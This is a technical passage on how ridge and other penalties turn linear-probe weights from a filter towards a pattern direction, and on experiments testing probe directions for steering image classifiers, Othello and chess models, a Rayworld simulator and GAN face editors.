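As *λ* falls to zero, the factor for every direction with positive variance approaches 1. If there are more examples than coordinates and no coordinate is exactly redundant, the ridge vector approaches the ordinary least-squares vector.

With fewer examples than coordinates, the many least-squares solutions differ only along directions in which the training data do not vary. For any positive *λ*, the ridge vector has no component along those directions, because it would add length without reducing the error. As *λ* approaches zero, the ridge vector therefore approaches the shortest least-squares solution, called the minimum-norm solution. For example, if two coordinates are always equal and the property equals their shared value, the weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5) all fit perfectly. Ridge regression gives identical coordinates equal weights, so its limit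 is (0.5, 0.5).

When *λ* is much larger than every variance, s/(s + λ) is close to s/λ, so the ridge vector is approximately Cw(0)/λ, which is p/λ. As *λ* grows, the vector's length approaches zero and its direction approaches that of the pattern p. In the example, the pattern is (4, 0.25), which is 41 degrees from the least-squares direction.

A strong ridge penalty therefore turns a filter into a pattern without the need to estimate or invert a covariance matrix. The conversion is complete only when the penalty is far too strong for the probe's raw predictions to be useful. A researcher who chooses *λ* by squared prediction error will normally choose a much weaker penalty.

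### Why a ridge direction can be the best edit

The smallest edit that raises w·h by a fixed amount is parallel to *w* if we measure size by Euclidean length, and to C*w* if we measure it by Mahalanobis length. The squared Mahalanobis length of an edit *u* is u·C⁻¹u, so a step of a given Euclidean length is larger in directions where representations vary less. A step of one standard deviation along any eigenvector of C has Mahalanobis length 1.

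The ridge vector is the best edit when both kinds of length matter. Let the cost of an edit be

‖u‖² + λ(u·C⁻¹u)

and look for the edit that raises the least-squares readout w(0)·h most for a given cost. At the best edit, the gradient of the readout must be parallel to the gradient of the cost, so w(0) must be a multiple of (I + λC⁻¹)u. Since I + λC⁻¹ equals C⁻¹(C + λI), solving for *u* gives

u ∝ (C + λI)⁻¹Cw(0) = w(λ)

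The proof requires *C* to be invertible. The objective uses the same *λ* as the regression, so a stronger ridge penalty is equivalent to putting more weight on staying in the region where representations normally lie.

In the example, a step along the least-squares vector raises the readout by 0.97 per unit of Mahalanobis length, compared with 1.77 for the ridge vector at *λ* = 1 and 2.06 for the pattern. Per unit of Euclidean length, the order is reversed, with gains of 1.41, 1.21 and 1.06 respectively. Compared with the least-squares vector, the ridge vector at *λ* = 1 therefore has about a seventh less gain per unit of Euclidean length and nearly twice the gain per unit of Mahalanobis length.

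Like the earlier result on the smallest edit, this result concerns the readout. It also applies to the output if the readout's weights equal the average gradient of the measured property, which happens when a decoder computes the property from Gaussian representations. The ridge vector is then the best small edit, on average, under the mixed cost. If the property shaped the representation instead, the pattern is the direction to aim for, and the ridge vector is useful only to the extent that it has turned towards the pattern.

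Cross-validation selects the *λ* that predicts best, which may not be the one that steers best. In a fixed number of dimensions, the best *λ* for prediction falls towards zero as the number of examples grows, because the weight estimates become less noisy. But having more examples doesn't reduce the need to avoid unusual representations when steering. A probe fitted to a very large dataset with a penalty tuned for prediction will therefore be close to the least-squares vector, even where a strongly penalised probe would steer better.

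### Yes-or-no labels and the regularised discriminant

For labels of 0 and 1, the ridge path runs from the Fisher discriminant to the difference of means. Let *k* stand for q(1 − q), the variance of the label. The pattern is then *k*δ, and the total covariance is the covariance within the classes plus a term for the gap between them:

C = S + kδδᵀ

Here δδᵀ is the matrix whose entries are the products of pairs of entries of δ. It has rank one, which means that it maps every vector onto a multiple of δ. The Sherman–Morrison formula gives the inverse of a matrix after such an addition. Applied to S + λI, it yields

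(C + λI)⁻¹kδ = [k / (1 + k δ·(S + λI)⁻¹δ)] × (S + λI)⁻¹δ

The bracket is a positive number, so it affects only the length of the weight vector. Ridge regression on two-class labels therefore has the direction (S + λI)⁻¹δ, where *λ* is the same as in the ridge penalty. Sadeghi and Becker use this one-parameter family to compare probing with steering. They identify it as a linear form of regularised discriminant analysis, which Friedman introduced in 1989.

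In the two-channel example with class means (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0), the ridge direction is (0.15 + *λ*, 0.30). At *λ* = 0 this is the discriminant, which is 63 degrees from the difference of means. The angle falls to 45 degrees at *λ* = 0.15 and 15 degrees at *λ* = 1.

A given *λ* means little without knowing how much the representations vary. Sadeghi and Becker therefore express it in units of *τ*, the average variance within the classes per coordinate. In the models they studied, *τ* is about 0.01 for LLaMA and between 4,000 and 7,000 for Gemma, so *λ* = 1 would be a very strong penalty in the first and a negligible one in the second. They also write S + λI as a multiple of

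(1 − γ)S + γτI, where γ = λ/(λ + τ)

The formula mixes the measured covariance with a spherical one that has the same total variance. The two get equal weight when *λ* = *τ*. In the two-channel example, *τ* is 0.585, and the direction at *λ* = *τ* is 22 degrees from the difference of means. Its scores correlate with the label at 0.86, compared with 0.92 for the discriminant and 0.83 for the difference of means.

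Hidden states usually have more coordinates than there are labelled texts, so the estimate of *S* has no inverse. Sadeghi and Becker show that as *λ* approaches zero, the direction approaches the part of δ that is perpendicular to every training example's deviation from its class mean. Along this direction, all training examples in the same class get exactly the same score, so the classes look perfectly separated. But the direction depends on which examples were sampled and may not resemble the population's Fisher discriminant. In a language model, a ridge probe with a very weak penalty usually has a direction of this kind.

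### Sampling noise

So far we have measured the rotation from a known least-squares vector. In practice a researcher has only an estimate of that vector, and the estimate is least reliable in the directions that ridge regression shrinks most. *Maximum Likelihood Ridge Regression* (2022) gives the variance of each component of the least-squares estimate as σ²/(*ns*), where *n* is the number of examples, σ² is the variance of the noise in the property, and *s* is the variance of the data along that component's direction. If one direction has a sixteenth of the variance of another, the component along it has sixteen times the sampling variance.

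In the case with variances 4 and 0.25, fitting to 20 examples with noise of variance 5 gives the least-squares estimate of the first weight a standard error of 0.25. The estimate of the second has a standard error of 1, as large as the weight itself. Ridge regression with *λ* = 0.25 multiplies the first estimate by 0.94 and the second by 0.5. This lowers the expected squared distance from the true weights from 1.06 to 0.56.

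The effect on the angle depends on the sample. If least squares returns (1, 2), it is 18 degrees from the true direction, and the ridge vector is within 2 degrees. If least squares returns the true direction, (1, 1), ridge regression introduces an error of 17 degrees. Ridge regression rotates every estimate towards the high-variance coordinate, which reduces the error when noise has exaggerated the other coordinate and increases it otherwise.

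For a component whose true value is *c*, the penalty that minimises expected squared error is λ = σ²/(nc²), which does not depend on the variance *s*. A single *λ* therefore suits all components only if the true weights are of similar size along every eigenvector. If the property depends mainly on a low-variance direction, ridge regression suppresses the most important part of the vector.

Elabid and colleagues compared ridge and least-squares probes on 14 molecular properties. Average R-squared was 0.707 with least squares and 0.741 with ridge regression, and for polar surface area it rose from 0.806 to 0.867. They attribute such gains to regularisation, which stabilises the readout. If the probes used the full training split of about 635,000 molecules, that explanation is doubtful, because sampling noise in 256 weights would increase the unexplained variance by only about 0.04 percent.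 The gap probably has another cause, such as different preprocessing or a much smaller fitting sample. It is also weak evidence about how far the penalty turned the vectors, since a large turn can leave R-squared almost unchanged.

### When coordinates are as numerous as examples

Gao and colleagues analyse the noise in a setting closer to language-model probing, where the number of coordinates is comparable to the number of examples. The coordinates are independent and Gaussian with equal variance. A fixed true weight vector determines each example's score, and an S-shaped curve converts that score into the probability of a "yes" label. The probe is a logistic regression with a ridge penalty. The numbers of examples and coordinates both grow without limit while their ratio stays fixed.

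The fitted weight vector can be split into two parts. One lies along the true vector and has length *A*. The other is perpendicular to it, has length *B*, and consists of noise that the probe has fitted. The theorem, which adapts a 2019 result by Salehi, Abbasi and Hassibi, states that *A* and *B* converge to fixed values in the limit. Three equations determine these values from the ratio of examples to coordinates, the signal strength and *λ*, provided that the equations have a unique solution.

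The proof reduces a problem with thousands of unknowns to one with a few. It first separates each representation into its component along the true vector, which alone determines the label probabilities, and a remainder that is independent of the labels. It then uses a theorem about Gaussian matrices to replace the large random matrix of remainders with two random vectors. The best direction for the part of the probe's weight vector perpendicular to the true vector is then easy to find, so only that part's length is left to optimise.

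The cosine between the fitted and the true vector is

A / √(A² + B²)

For two probes trained on separate samples, the noise parts are nearly perpendicular to each other, and the cosine between the probes is approximately

A² / (A² + B²)

If *A* is 2 and *B* is 1, each probe has a cosine of 0.89 with the true vector, and the two probes have a cosine of 0.80 with each other. The second cosine is the square of the first, so a researcher could in principle estimate a direction's accuracy from the agreement between two fits. This estimate requires independent samples. Gao and colleagues' stability test drops a random fifth of the data each time, so any two probes share most of their examples and some of their noise. An accuracy estimated from their agreement will therefore tend to be too high.

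For a given signal strength, the probe's accuracy depends only on the ratio A/B. Accuracy is 50 percent when the ratio is zero and rises with the ratio to the best value that the random labels allow. In this model, the *λ* that classifies new examples best therefore also gives the direction closest to the true one, so cross-validation is a sound way to choose it. This conclusion relies on the variances being equal. In the example with variances 4 and 0.25, the vector could turn by 31 degrees and still predict almost as well, so a good predictive score did not guarantee a good direction.

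In Gao and colleagues' model, the penalty rotates the direction because variances in a finite sample differ even though the true variances are equal. There would be no rotation with unlimited data. With four examples per coordinate, the sample variances along the eigenvectors range from about 0.25 to 2.25 times the true value. Ridge regression treats these accidental differences like real ones and shrinks the weight vector most along the directions in which the sample happened to vary least.

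The theory therefore explains the stability of the probe's vector better than it explains steering. Its true vector generates the labels, so it is a filter, a direction that reads the property. With equal variances it is also the pattern, a direction that imitates a change in the property, so the theory does not separate the two. In a real language model, a ridge probe could return the same vector from every sample, and that vector could still steer poorly.

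Gao and colleagues used real hidden states to test the prediction that accuracy depends mainly on the ratio of examples to coordinates. They varied the number of examples in 12 combinations of model, dataset and layer, and compared the measured accuracy with a predictor based on the theory. With the best *λ* for each combination, the median correlation was 0.90. Accuracy nearly always rises with more examples, so this is a fairly easy test to pass. It also does not check the predicted angles.

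### Standardising the coordinates first

Many researchers divide each coordinate by its standard deviation before fitting a probe. Without a penalty this makes no difference to the final vector, once they convert the weights back. With a penalty it changes every point on the path. Let *D* be the diagonal matrix of the coordinate variances. Ridge regression on standardised coordinates, converted back into a probe for the original ones, gives

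(C + λD)⁻¹p

The penalty on each weight is now proportional to the variance of its coordinate. As *λ* grows, the direction approaches D⁻¹p instead of *p*. Each entry of D⁻¹p is the slope from a separate regression of the property on that coordinate alone. For a yes-or-no property, this direction is the difference of means with each entry divided by its coordinate's variance.

The two limits can be far apart. If the class means differ by 2 in both coordinates, and the coordinates have variances 1 and 100, one limit is in the direction of the difference of means, (2, 2), and the limit after standardising is proportional to (2, 0.02), 44 degrees away.

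Standardising can also remove the rotation. In the example with variances 4 and 0.25, the coordinates are uncorrelated, so *D* equals *C* and the ridge vector is (1, 1)/(1 + *λ*), which has the same direction for every *λ*. Correlations between coordinates still cause rotation. In the earlier example of a signal and a disturbance, the ridge direction after standardising is (1 + *λ*, −1), which moves from the filter (1, −1) towards the pattern (1, 0) as *λ* grows.

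After the fit, Gao and colleagues divide the weights by the standard deviations, which is the correct conversion for a probe. The correct conversion for an edit is to multiply by them, because a step of one unit in a standardised coordinate is a step of one standard deviation in the original one. With a very strong penalty, multiplying recovers the pattern *p* and dividing gives D⁻¹p. Gao and colleagues' direction therefore does not approach the difference of means as the penalty grows, whereas Sadeghi and Becker's does.

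### Other penalties and related paths

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, define the ridge penalty using the weight vector's length instead of its squared length. This changes which *λ* produces each direction but leaves the set of directions unchanged, except that a large enough penalty now makes the vector exactly zero.

Unlike ridge, the lasso penalises the sum of the absolute weights and sets many weights to exactly zero. As the penalty grows, the last nonzero weight is usually that of the coordinate with the largest covariance with the property. In the example with variances 4 and 0.25, the lasso minimises half the average squared error plus *λ* times the sum of the absolute weights. At *λ* = 0.25 the second weight is already zero and the vector is (0.94, 0). It has turned by 45 degrees, past the direction of the pattern. Rotating the coordinate system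 can change the lasso direction completely, although it leaves the ridge direction unchanged in space. A sparse vector is therefore a natural steering direction only if there is reason to think individual coordinates carry separate meanings.

Logistic regression without a penalty has no finite solution when a hyperplane separates the two classes perfectly. Doubling a weight vector that separates them always lowers the loss, so the weights grow without limit, and the final vector can depend on when the software stops. Gao and colleagues tested six datasets at 28 layers each, and a linear classifier reached zero training error in 152 of the 168 cases. Any positive ridge penalty gives a finite solution. As the penalty grows, the direction approaches the difference of the class means, as it does for two-class least squares. On separable data, the direction is close to the one with the widest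 margin when the penalty is near zero.

Continuum regression, which Stone and Brooks introduced in 1990, extends the path beyond the pattern. Fel and colleagues use it to place the probe and the difference of means in one family. For a direction *v* of length one, let R²(v) be the squared correlation between v·h and the property, and V(v) the variance of v·h. The method picks the direction that maximises

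R²(v) × V(v)^γ

At γ = 0 only prediction matters, and the solution is the least-squares direction. At γ = 1 the product is proportional to (v·p)², which is largest along the pattern. As γ grows further, variance dominates and the direction turns towards the first principal component, the direction in which the representation varies most regardless of the property. Setting the derivative to zero shows that for γ between 0 and 1 the solutions are ridge directions, with λ = γV(v)/(1 − γ). The example's vector at λ = 1 corresponds to a γ of about 0.21. Values of γ above 1 would require a negative λ, so a ridge penalty cannot produce the corresponding directions.

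Fel and colleagues tested directions from this family on a task related to steering. They trained classifiers to tell landbirds from waterbirds using the frozen representations of the image model DINOv2. In the training pictures, the background always matched the type of bird, so a classifier could succeed using only the background. To prevent this, they penalised the classifier for relying on an estimated background direction and measured accuracy on the worst-performing combination of bird and background. With the least-squares direction, this accuracy was about 61 percent for a linear classifier and 63 percent for a nonlinear one. Accuracy rose quickly as γ increased, levelled off for γ between 1 and 2, and fell again as the direction approached the principal component.

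The part of this curve below γ = 1 is the ridge path, so a stronger penalty gave a better background direction but a worse background detector. The task favours the pattern by design because it rewards finding the direction in which the background shifts the representation. The task did not involve adding the vector to a representation and measuring a generated output.

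## Experiments where the true direction is known

Experimenters can check a direction against the right answer if they plant a property in the data or control the simulator that produces the data. For a planted property, they measure the angle between the estimated direction and the true shift. With a simulator, they test whether an edit to the model changes its output in the same way that the corresponding edit to the simulator changes the simulator's output.

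### A planted direction in two dimensions

Pahde and colleagues study concept activation vectors, which are directions in a hidden layer of an image classifier that represent human concepts such as "band-aid". Researchers usually use a linear probe's weight vector as this direction. The probe is most often a support-vector machine, which maximises the margin between examples with and without the concept.

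The first test uses simulated representations with two coordinates. The concept adds (1, 0), so the true direction is the first axis. Both coordinates also contain independent Gaussian noise of variance σ². Pahde and colleagues then add a disturbance, a standard Gaussian variable multiplied by (sin τ, cos τ), and vary the angle τ. Every weight vector of the form (1, w₂) gives the same gap between the mean scores of the two classes, but the scores vary least when

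w₂ = −sin τ cos τ / (σ² + cos² τ)

A probe that separates the classes well therefore puts weight on the second coordinate, although the concept never changes that coordinate. Pahde and colleagues prove that the expected likelihood in logistic regression rises as the variance of the scores falls. They prove a similar result for support-vector machines with a strict margin, but it covers fewer cases because it needs both a large sample and separable classes. With Gaussian noise, the classes stop being separable once the sample is large enough.

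With σ² = 0.1 and τ = 45°, w₂ is −0.83, so the direction that best separates the classes is 40 degrees from the planted one. A ridge penalty acts like added noise, so for a least-squares probe σ² becomes σ² + *λ* in the formula. The table shows how this changes the angle and the AUROC.

| λ | Weight vector (first weight set to 1) | Angle from the planted direction | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, −0.83) | 40° | 0.95 |
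| 0.1 | (1, −0.71) | 36° | 0.95 |
| 1 | (1, −0.31) | 17° | 0.89 |
| 10 | (1, −0.05) | 3° | 0.83 |
| towards infinity (the pattern) | (1, 0) | 0° | 0.82 |

Someone who chose *λ* by AUROC would reject the settings whose weight vectors point almost exactly in the true direction. With equally large classes, labels of 0 and 1, and half the average squared error as the loss, the lasso recovers the true direction, (1, 0), exactly for penalties between about 0.09 and 0.25. This works only because the concept happens to lie along a coordinate axis.

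In a second variation, Pahde and colleagues multiply the first coordinate by 1,000. As with the earlier change of units, this shrinks the probe's weight on that coordinate and enlarges the true shift. If sampling noise had given an unpenalised logistic probe the weights (1, 0.05), an error of 3 degrees, the rescaling would change them to (0.001, 0.05), an error of 89 degrees. A difference of means with the same initial error would go from (1, 0.05) to (1000, 0.05), which is closer to the true direction. Standardising the coordinates before the fit prevents the problem, but Pahde and colleagues note that researchers often skip this step.

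A wrong direction can also lead to a wrong conclusion about the model. In a third simulation, a linear classifier has the weights (1, −1) and the concept shifts the representation along (1, 1), so the concept has no effect on the classifier's output. Adding the difference of means leaves the output unchanged, but adding the probe's weight vector changes it by an amount that depends on the angle of the disturbance. Someone who steered with the probe would wrongly conclude that the classifier relies on the concept, because the edit also moved the representation in a direction unrelated to the concept.

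### Planted features in image classifiers

Pahde and colleagues repeated the comparison on three trained image classifiers, VGG16, ResNet18 and EfficientNet-B0. They stamped a text timestamp onto 1 percent of the melanoma images in a skin-cancer dataset and brightened 20 percent of the hand X-rays in one age group of a bone-age dataset. They also generated ten classes of cartoon birds. They gave each class one defining part, such as a yellow beak of a certain shape, and chose the other parts at random.

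They measured the true direction by passing the same picture through the classifier with and without the feature and subtracting one representation from the other. They scored each candidate direction by its average cosine similarity to these differences. In all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16, and on all three datasets, the pattern was closer to the true direction than the support-vector weights were, but the support-vector weights had the higher AUROC. Ridge, lasso and logistic weights followed the same trend. Centring and rescaling the coordinates brought the probe weights closer to the true direction, but the pattern was still closer.

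The pattern has an advantage in this test because a difference of means estimates the average of these shifts. A fairer test measures the effect on the classifier's output. Each bird class depends on a single part, so a small step along that part's direction should change the class score consistently. Pahde and colleagues calculated the share of pictures in which the step raised the score, then measured how far that share was from one half. In VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0, the pattern reached the maximum distance of 0.5, but the probes fell short. In ResNet18, every method reached the maximum.

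### Othello and chess

Board games offer a stricter test, because the rules determine the correct output after an edit. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) introduced Othello-GPT, a small language model trained to continue lists of Othello moves, with no board in its training data. In Othello, two players place black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board, and a move flips any opposing discs it encloses in a line. A nonlinear probe could recover the board position from the hidden state, but linear probes did poorly.

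Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that linear probes had low accuracy because of how the discs were labelled. A linear probe for black, white or empty squares reached at most 75 percent accuracy. When they relabelled the discs as "mine" or "yours" from the viewpoint of the player about to move, accuracy rose to 99.6 percent. A disc that stays the same colour switches between "mine" and "yours" every turn, so a fixed linear formula could not track black and white.

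They then steered with the probe's vectors. To turn an opponent's disc into one of the current player's, they added the "mine" vector for that square to the hidden state at every layer. To erase a disc, they added the "empty" vector. In each of 1,000 test positions, they compared the model's most likely moves with the legal moves on the altered board and counted the wrong and missing moves. Flipping a disc with the probe vector gave an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without an edit and 0.12 for an older method that adjusts the hidden state by repeated gradient steps on a nonlinear probe. Erasing a disc gave 0.02 errors, compared with 2.73 without an edit and 0.11 for the older method.

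A probe's weight vector can therefore be an excellent steering direction. These error rates compare the probe only with the gradient method and with no edit, so they don't show whether a difference of means would have done better. It would also have had little room to improve on the probe.

*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) repeated the experiments on smaller models. The probes were about equally accurate at a given layer whether the model had one, four or eight layers. Steering a model with four layers and one attention head worked about as well as steering the original model, which had eight layers and eight heads.

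Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained a similar model on real chess games written as text. The model predicts the next character, and estimating the players' skill helps because strong and weak players make different moves. Karvonen derived a vector for player skill and added it to the model's activations, which raised its win rate by a factor of up to 2.6. The study used both linear probes and contrastive activations, which are differences between the representations of contrasting examples. The factor of 2.6 is a best case, not a comparison of the two methods. It is also weaker evidence about the direction than the Othello results, because many changes to a model could raise its win rate, whereas an Othello edit has to produce one particular set of legal moves.

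### Scoring an edit against a simulator

Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026), in *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, asked which properties of an environment make a model steerable. They trained transformers of the same size on Othello, on three simplified versions of it and on a simulated physical world called Rayworld. They scored every edit against the output that the simulator gives after the same change:

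Edit Index = (d_old − d_new) / (d_old + d_new)

Here d_new is the distance from the model's edited prediction to the simulator's output after the change, and d_old is the distance to its output without the change. Both cover only the parts of the output that should differ. The index is +1 for a perfect edit and −1 for a prediction that still matches the old output. If d_old is three times d_new, the index is +0.5.

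A second score, Edit Fidelity, covers the whole output. It is 1 minus the ratio of the edited prediction's error to the unedited prediction's error, with both errors measured against the new output. It is 1 for a perfect edit, 0 for an edit that leaves the error unchanged, and negative for one that increases it. Brodjian and colleagues call an edit successful if its index is at least +0.4 and its fidelity at least 0.25.

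To steer with a probe that predicts several variables, they used the pseudoinverse of its weight matrix. This gives the smallest edit that moves all the probe's predictions to their targets, and it generalises the formula for a single weight vector. They compared it with an inverse map, a small neural network that predicts the representation from the simulator's state. They trained the inverse map without any edited examples. To edit a representation, they replaced it at one layer with the map's output for the new state.

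The table shows how well a linear probe read each environment and how well the two edits worked. The readability score is R-squared for Rayworld positions and velocities. For categories, such as the Othello board, it is the share of a trivial guesser's errors that the probe avoids.

| Environment | Readability | Edit Index, pseudoinverse | Edit Index, inverse map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Othello | 0.975 | +0.82 | +0.81 |
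| Othello with looser placement rules | 0.947 | +0.35 | +0.66 |
| The same, without flipping | 0.988 | −0.23 | −0.03 |
| Standard placement, without flipping | 1.000 | −0.95 | −0.93 |
| Rayworld, 128 rays | 0.872 | −0.10 | +0.59 |
| Rayworld, 5 rays, positions in categories | 0.926 | +0.51 | +0.91 |

Steering fails most completely in the version of Othello where a linear probe reads disc colours perfectly. This version has no flipping but keeps the standard placement rule, so every game fills in the same checkerboard pattern and a disc's square determines its colour. A linear probe can read the colours even from an untrained network. The trained model does not need to represent colour separately from position, so an edit may have nothing to change.

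The version with looser placement and no flipping is less clear-cut, because legal moves there still depend on colour. An inverse map fitted to a single step of the game reached +0.86, so the model can be edited, but the probe's directions did not manage to edit it.

### Rayworld and curved representations

In Rayworld, two discs move at constant speed across a trapezoidal area. An observer at a fixed point sends out 128 rays. Each ray returns the brightness of the nearest disc it hits, or zero if it hits nothing. The model receives only these rows of 128 numbers and learns to predict the next row. The simulator's state consists of each disc's position and velocity, eight numbers in total. An edit moves one disc to a random place and leaves both velocities unchanged.

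Brodjian and colleagues also tested the pattern, which they obtained by regressing the representation on the simulator's state. They tried both the pattern and the pseudoinverse at different layers and strengths, applying the edit at one layer or repeating it at every later one. The best result was an Edit Index of −0.02 with a fidelity of 0.02, compared with +0.59 and 0.66 for the inverse map. The unedited model has an Edit Index of −0.93. With almost no gain in fidelity, the rise to −0.02 means that the edit disturbed the old picture without producing the new one, not that it moved the disc halfway.

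A suitable representation exists. When Brodjian and colleagues ran the model on a complete history of the edited world and copied one layer's representation into the original run, the index reached +0.91. The probe's edit did not produce this representation, even though it moved the probe's output exactly to the target.

This can happen with a row of three pixels. Suppose the representation is (1, 0, 0) when a disc is at position 1, (0, 1, 0) at position 2 and (0, 0, 1) at position 3. A probe with weights (−1, 0, 1) and a constant of 2 gives the position perfectly. Moving the disc from position 1 to position 2 requires adding (−1, 1, 0), but the smallest edit that raises the probe's reading by 1 is (−0.5, 0, 0.5). That edit produces (0.5, 0, 0.5), for which the probe's reading is 2, although the picture has half a disc at each of positions 1 and 3 and nothing at position 2.

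If the three positions are equally common, the pattern also points along (−1, 0, 1), and so does the ridge vector for every value of *λ*. Choosing between filter and pattern doesn't help here, because the correct edit depends on the starting position. The representation follows a curved path as the disc moves, so no single direction can follow it. Fel and colleagues make the same general point that a linear probe can read a property with a curved representation, even when changing the property takes a nonlinear edit.

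Brodjian and colleagues explain the failure more specifically. When they passed the representation at each layer directly to the model's output step, a rough version of the next row of pixels appeared by layer 3 and most of the row by layer 5. The inverse map began to work at the same depth. They conclude that the model gradually builds an image of the next observation without ever forming a two-dimensional map of the discs, and that the inverse map reproduces this partial image. The images of a moving disc follow a curved path, as in the three-pixel example.

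Their comparison does not isolate curvature, because the inverse map is nonlinear but also replaces the whole representation, whereas steering adds a vector to the existing one. Brodjian and colleagues got better evidence by relabelling the discs' positions as categories, which gave the probe a separate direction for each one. In the three-pixel example, an edit could then remove "position 1" and add "position 2". With 5 rays, the pseudoinverse's index rose from +0.14 for continuous positions to +0.51 for categories. With 128 rays and 3,736 categories it fell to −0.31, but the probe could hardly read that many categories.

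Changing the training also made the model more steerable. Brodjian and colleagues rendered each frame from a different viewpoint and required the model to form its representation before it received the next viewpoint, so it could no longer rely on a drawing from one viewpoint. With 8 rays, the pseudoinverse's index for continuous positions rose from +0.21 to +0.55. The gain disappeared when the model still had access to the whole history after receiving the viewpoint.

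### Penalising a model along the filter or the pattern

If a classifier relies on an irrelevant feature, a researcher can also use that feature's direction in training, by penalising the classifier for responding to steps along it. In the two-channel example, where the signal has the pattern (1, 0) and the filter (1, −1), a classifier with weights (1, 1) responds fully to the signal. Its output does not change along the filter, so a penalty on the filter direction would be zero. The same penalty would be positive for a classifier with weights (0, 1), which does not respond to the signal.

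Pahde and colleagues tested this on classifiers that had learned to use the planted timestamp or brightness. They then trained the classifiers further, penalising the squared change in output per unit step along each candidate direction. The table gives accuracy on test pictures that all contain the planted feature, on which a classifier that still relies on that feature does badly.

| Direction penalised | VGG16, brightness | VGG16, timestamp | ResNet18, brightness | ResNet18, timestamp |
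|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Lasso | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| Ridge | 0.61 | 0.31 | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| Logistic | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.74 | 0.60 |
| Support-vector | 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| Pattern | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.73 |

The pattern worked best in three of the four cases, with its largest lead on the timestamp in VGG16. It did worse than the logistic and support-vector weights on brightness in ResNet18, possibly because other useful signals correlate with brightness there. For the timestamp in ResNet18, the pattern worked best but also reduced accuracy on pictures without the timestamp from 0.84 to 0.76, compared with 0.83 after the ridge penalty.

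Fel and colleagues found a similar result when classifying landbirds and waterbirds. To estimate the background direction, they placed each of 64 birds on both a land and a water background, so that the type of bird could not confound the estimate. With the image model frozen, accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background was about 90 percent with the penalty along the difference of means, and about 80 percent with a logistic probe fitted to the same balanced pictures. Accuracy also fell as random changes moved the direction away from the difference of means.

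When Fel and colleagues trained the image model as well, the original difference of means stopped being a good direction to penalise, because training moved the background information to a different direction. They solved this by recalculating the difference of means every 100 steps. Worst-group accuracy was then between 93 and 97.7 percent, depending on the form of the penalty, compared with 51.6 percent for ordinary training.

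### From planted to natural properties

Planted features are easier to handle than natural ones because the experimenter adds them independently of everything else. Pahde and colleagues also tried to remove the influence of real band-aids in the skin-cancer pictures. In VGG16, the share of the decision that an attribution method assigned to the band-aid fell from 0.51 to 0.31 with the pattern, but only to 0.50 with ridge weights. In ResNet18, no method changed this share or the accuracy, probably because the classifier hardly used band-aids.

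In natural data, properties often occur together, and a difference of means then mixes them. Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, steered an image generator along the pattern for "wearing a necktie" in photographs of celebrities. The edit added neckties but also moustaches and glasses, which are more common in pictures of men. The researchers reduced this side effect by adjusting the directions of 40 concepts together until they were nearly perpendicular.

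They also planted a correlation of this kind by adding a white box to half of the pictures with a timestamp and to 10 percent of those without one. If the shifts caused by the two features add up, the difference of means for the timestamp contains 0.4 times the shift for the box. Removing this direction from a classifier's representations made the classifier much less accurate on clean pictures, while removing the adjusted direction did not. Making directions perpendicular is not a general solution, though, because the true shifts may not be perpendicular. With labels for both features, regressing the representation on the two labels together would separate the shifts without assuming that they are perpendicular.

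A natural property may also need more than one direction. Fel and colleagues trained a classifier to detect collapsed lungs on chest X-rays in which every patient with the condition also had a chest drain. Penalising an eight-dimensional space of drain-related directions worked better than penalising a single direction. Drains differ in position, side and angle, so they may affect the representation differently from one X-ray to the next.

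Researchers can check for this without knowing the true direction if they can make pairs of examples that differ only in the property. If the differences between the paired representations all point in roughly the same direction, a single steering vector can approximate the change. In the three-pixel example they don't, because the shift from position 1 to 2 and the shift from position 2 to 3 have a cosine similarity of −0.5, even though a linear probe predicts the position perfectly.

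## Traversals of image and molecule generators, measured after decoding

Every point on a traversal of a generator's latent space decodes to an image or a molecule, so researchers can test a steering direction by measuring the outputs, without knowing the true direction. Researchers first steered with a probe's weights to edit images of faces, and they judged the results mostly by eye. Later studies of molecules recalculated the property at every step, which revealed more of the failures.

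### Editing faces with a classifier's weights

In *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing*, Shen, Gu and colleagues (2019) introduced InterFaceGAN, a method for editing faces from two generative adversarial networks, PGGAN and StyleGAN. They generated 500,000 faces from random codes and scored each face for five attributes with a separate image classifier. For each attribute, they trained a linear support-vector machine to distinguish the codes of the 10,000 highest-scoring faces from those of the 10,000 lowest-scoring faces. They left out the middle because the image classifier was unreliable on ambiguous faces. They used the support-vector machine's weight vector, which is perpendicular to its decision boundary, as the steering direction. Depending on the attribute, adding this vector to a code could turn the head, add a smile or glasses, or change the apparent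 age or gender.

The probes classified 96 to 100 percent of held-out clear cases correctly, but only 75 to 90 percent of the other 480,000 faces. Shen and colleagues present the edits as example pictures, which show that the attribute changed but not how often or how steadily. In these pictures, the face no longer looked like the same person once its code was more than about 5 units from the boundary, a distance that fewer than one in a million random codes exceed.

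Edits had side effects too. Making a face older also made it more male, and adding glasses changed both age and gender. With Gaussian codes, the probes' weight vectors predict these side effects. If *n₁* and *n₂* are weight vectors of length one and the codes have identity covariance, the correlation between the scores n₁·h and n₂·h is n₁·n₂, the cosine between the vectors. Shen and colleagues compared these cosines with the correlations between the attributes in the generated faces. The cosine and correlation were 0.49 and 0.42 for age and gender, 0.52 and 0.47 for gender and glasses, and 0.38 and 0.35 for age and glasses. The vectors for pose and smile were nearly perpendicular to the others, and these two attributes were nearly uncorrelated with the rest.

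To change one attribute and leave another alone, they subtracted the shared part:

n₁ − (n₁·n₂)n₂

A step along this vector leaves the second probe's score unchanged but raises the first score by less. With a cosine of 0.49 between the two probes' weight vectors, a step of length one raises the first score by 0.87 instead of 1. In the example pictures, the corrected age direction made faces older without making them more male.

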